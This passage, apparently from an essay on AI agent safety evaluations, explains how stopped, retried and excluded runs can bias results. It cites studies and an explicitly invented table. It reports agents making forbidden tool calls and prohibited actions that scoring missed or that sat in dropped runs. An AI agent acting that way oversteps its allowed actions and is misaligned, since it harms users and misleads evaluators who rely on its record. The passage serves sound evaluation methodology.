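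Lehmann and Vahdati had no preregistered plan for the analysis. When they later repeated some evaluations, they didn't set a rule for resuming games until after the first failure. The affected set of games had no score yet, but they had already calculated the averages for three other sets. They disclosed this, and nothing suggests that those averages influenced the rule, though setting it before the first run would have removed any doubt.

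### Exclusion rules fixed in advance

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues did write their rules down first. They studied whether agents use fewer tokens on well-structured code, measuring structure with CodeHealth, a quality score from 1 to 10. Four agents reviewed each of 465 code changes, and a fifth fixed the problems they found. The team did this with each of three models, for a total of 1,395 runs. The study was observational and did not test a safety intervention, but it had the same kinds of stopped run.

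Its rules distinguished failures by cause. The software retried infrastructure failures until they succeeded. A software guard could end a session early if the agent was stuck in a loop or making no progress. If the guard stopped a review, the run stayed in the analysis, because the wasted tokens were part of the cost that the team wanted to measure. If it stopped the fixing stage, the team excluded the run because it had no complete result. These 28 runs, or 2%, were the only exclusions, so all exclusions resulted from the agents' behaviour rather than infrastructure failures.

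The rule for reviews mattered more. For the model Qwen3.6, the guard had stopped at least one review in 103 of the 461 remaining runs. In the planned analysis, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 4.8% fewer tokens. Excluding the 103 runs reduced the figure to about 2.6%, with a confidence interval that included zero. The excluded runs had a median cost 2.6 times that of the others and involved lower-quality code, so leaving them out removed many of the cases that produced the association.

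In the team's pilot study, by contrast, stopped reviews appeared unrelated to code quality, and excluding them strengthened the association for the model concerned. Evaluators should therefore not rely on a small pilot to show that a kind of dropped run is harmless.

Fixing a rule in advance stops researchers from choosing the exclusions that give the result they want, but the excluded runs may still differ from the rest. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues therefore also planned to repeat their analysis without the stopped sessions, and this repeat shows that the result for Qwen3.6 depends on those sessions.

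They filed their registration a day after the review agents had started work, but wrote in it that the agents had not yet run. They later corrected this small error publicly. When they filed, no run had reached the fixing stage, so no complete result existed, and they had not looked at the early token counts.

### What an evaluation should report

Both studies are informative because readers can see how many attempts failed, where and why. None of the repositories that Masters and colleagues audited reported failures beside the headline score. A small table would be enough for the invented test, with invented causes added here:

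| | Assigned | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Runs assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Consulted the policy | 600 | No access |
| Finished | 850 (570 consulted, 280 did not) | 800 |
| Unsafe, among finished | 169 (57 consulted, 112 did not) | 240 |
| Dropped | 150 (30 consulted, 120 did not) | 200 |
| Dropped: provider outage | 40 | 40 |
| Dropped: memory, time or token limit | 60 | 110 |
| Dropped: refusal logged as an error | 20 | 10 |
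| Dropped: grader failure | 20 | 30 |
| Dropped: excluded after reading | 10 | 10 |
| Prohibited action in a dropped run's log | 30 | 50 |

Readers can use these counts to recompute the point estimates, the worst-case and trimming ranges, and the tipping points. The limits can explain why more control runs dropped, but outages cannot, because they were equally common in both arms. Evaluators should therefore check whether control agents reached the limits while stalling or while doing something prohibited. Runs dropped for an "unknown" cause need their own row, since ignoring those runs is the hardest to justify. If evaluators repeated tasks, they should publish the same counts for each task, and if they retried runs, they should report the number of extra attempts in each arm.

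The evaluators should settle four matters in writing before anyone sees an outcome:

- **Outcomes.** They should decide which events count as results and which as missing data. A refusal might count as safe, for instance, and a lost log as missing.
- **Retries.** They should name the failures that justify another attempt, set a maximum number and state which attempt will count. Taking the first attempt that finishes is acceptable for outages, but the original log should stay in the record.
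- **Exclusions.** Whoever removes a run after reading its transcript should not know its arm, and should keep the original score with the reason.
- **Sensitivity.** They should choose the range of p₁ and p₀ that they consider credible, since after seeing the results it is tempting to choose one that stops just short of the tipping point.

Software can produce part of this record. Masters and colleagues propose publishing each score with a "drops manifest" that lists the data, filters and exclusions used to calculate it. They also want researchers to publish the runs where privacy and licensing allow. When they rescored saved outputs from existing benchmarks and changed only the scoring rule, results changed by up to 20.9 percentage points. In one published set of agent runs, they found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe had made forbidden tool calls. They could check this only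 because the developers had kept the logs.
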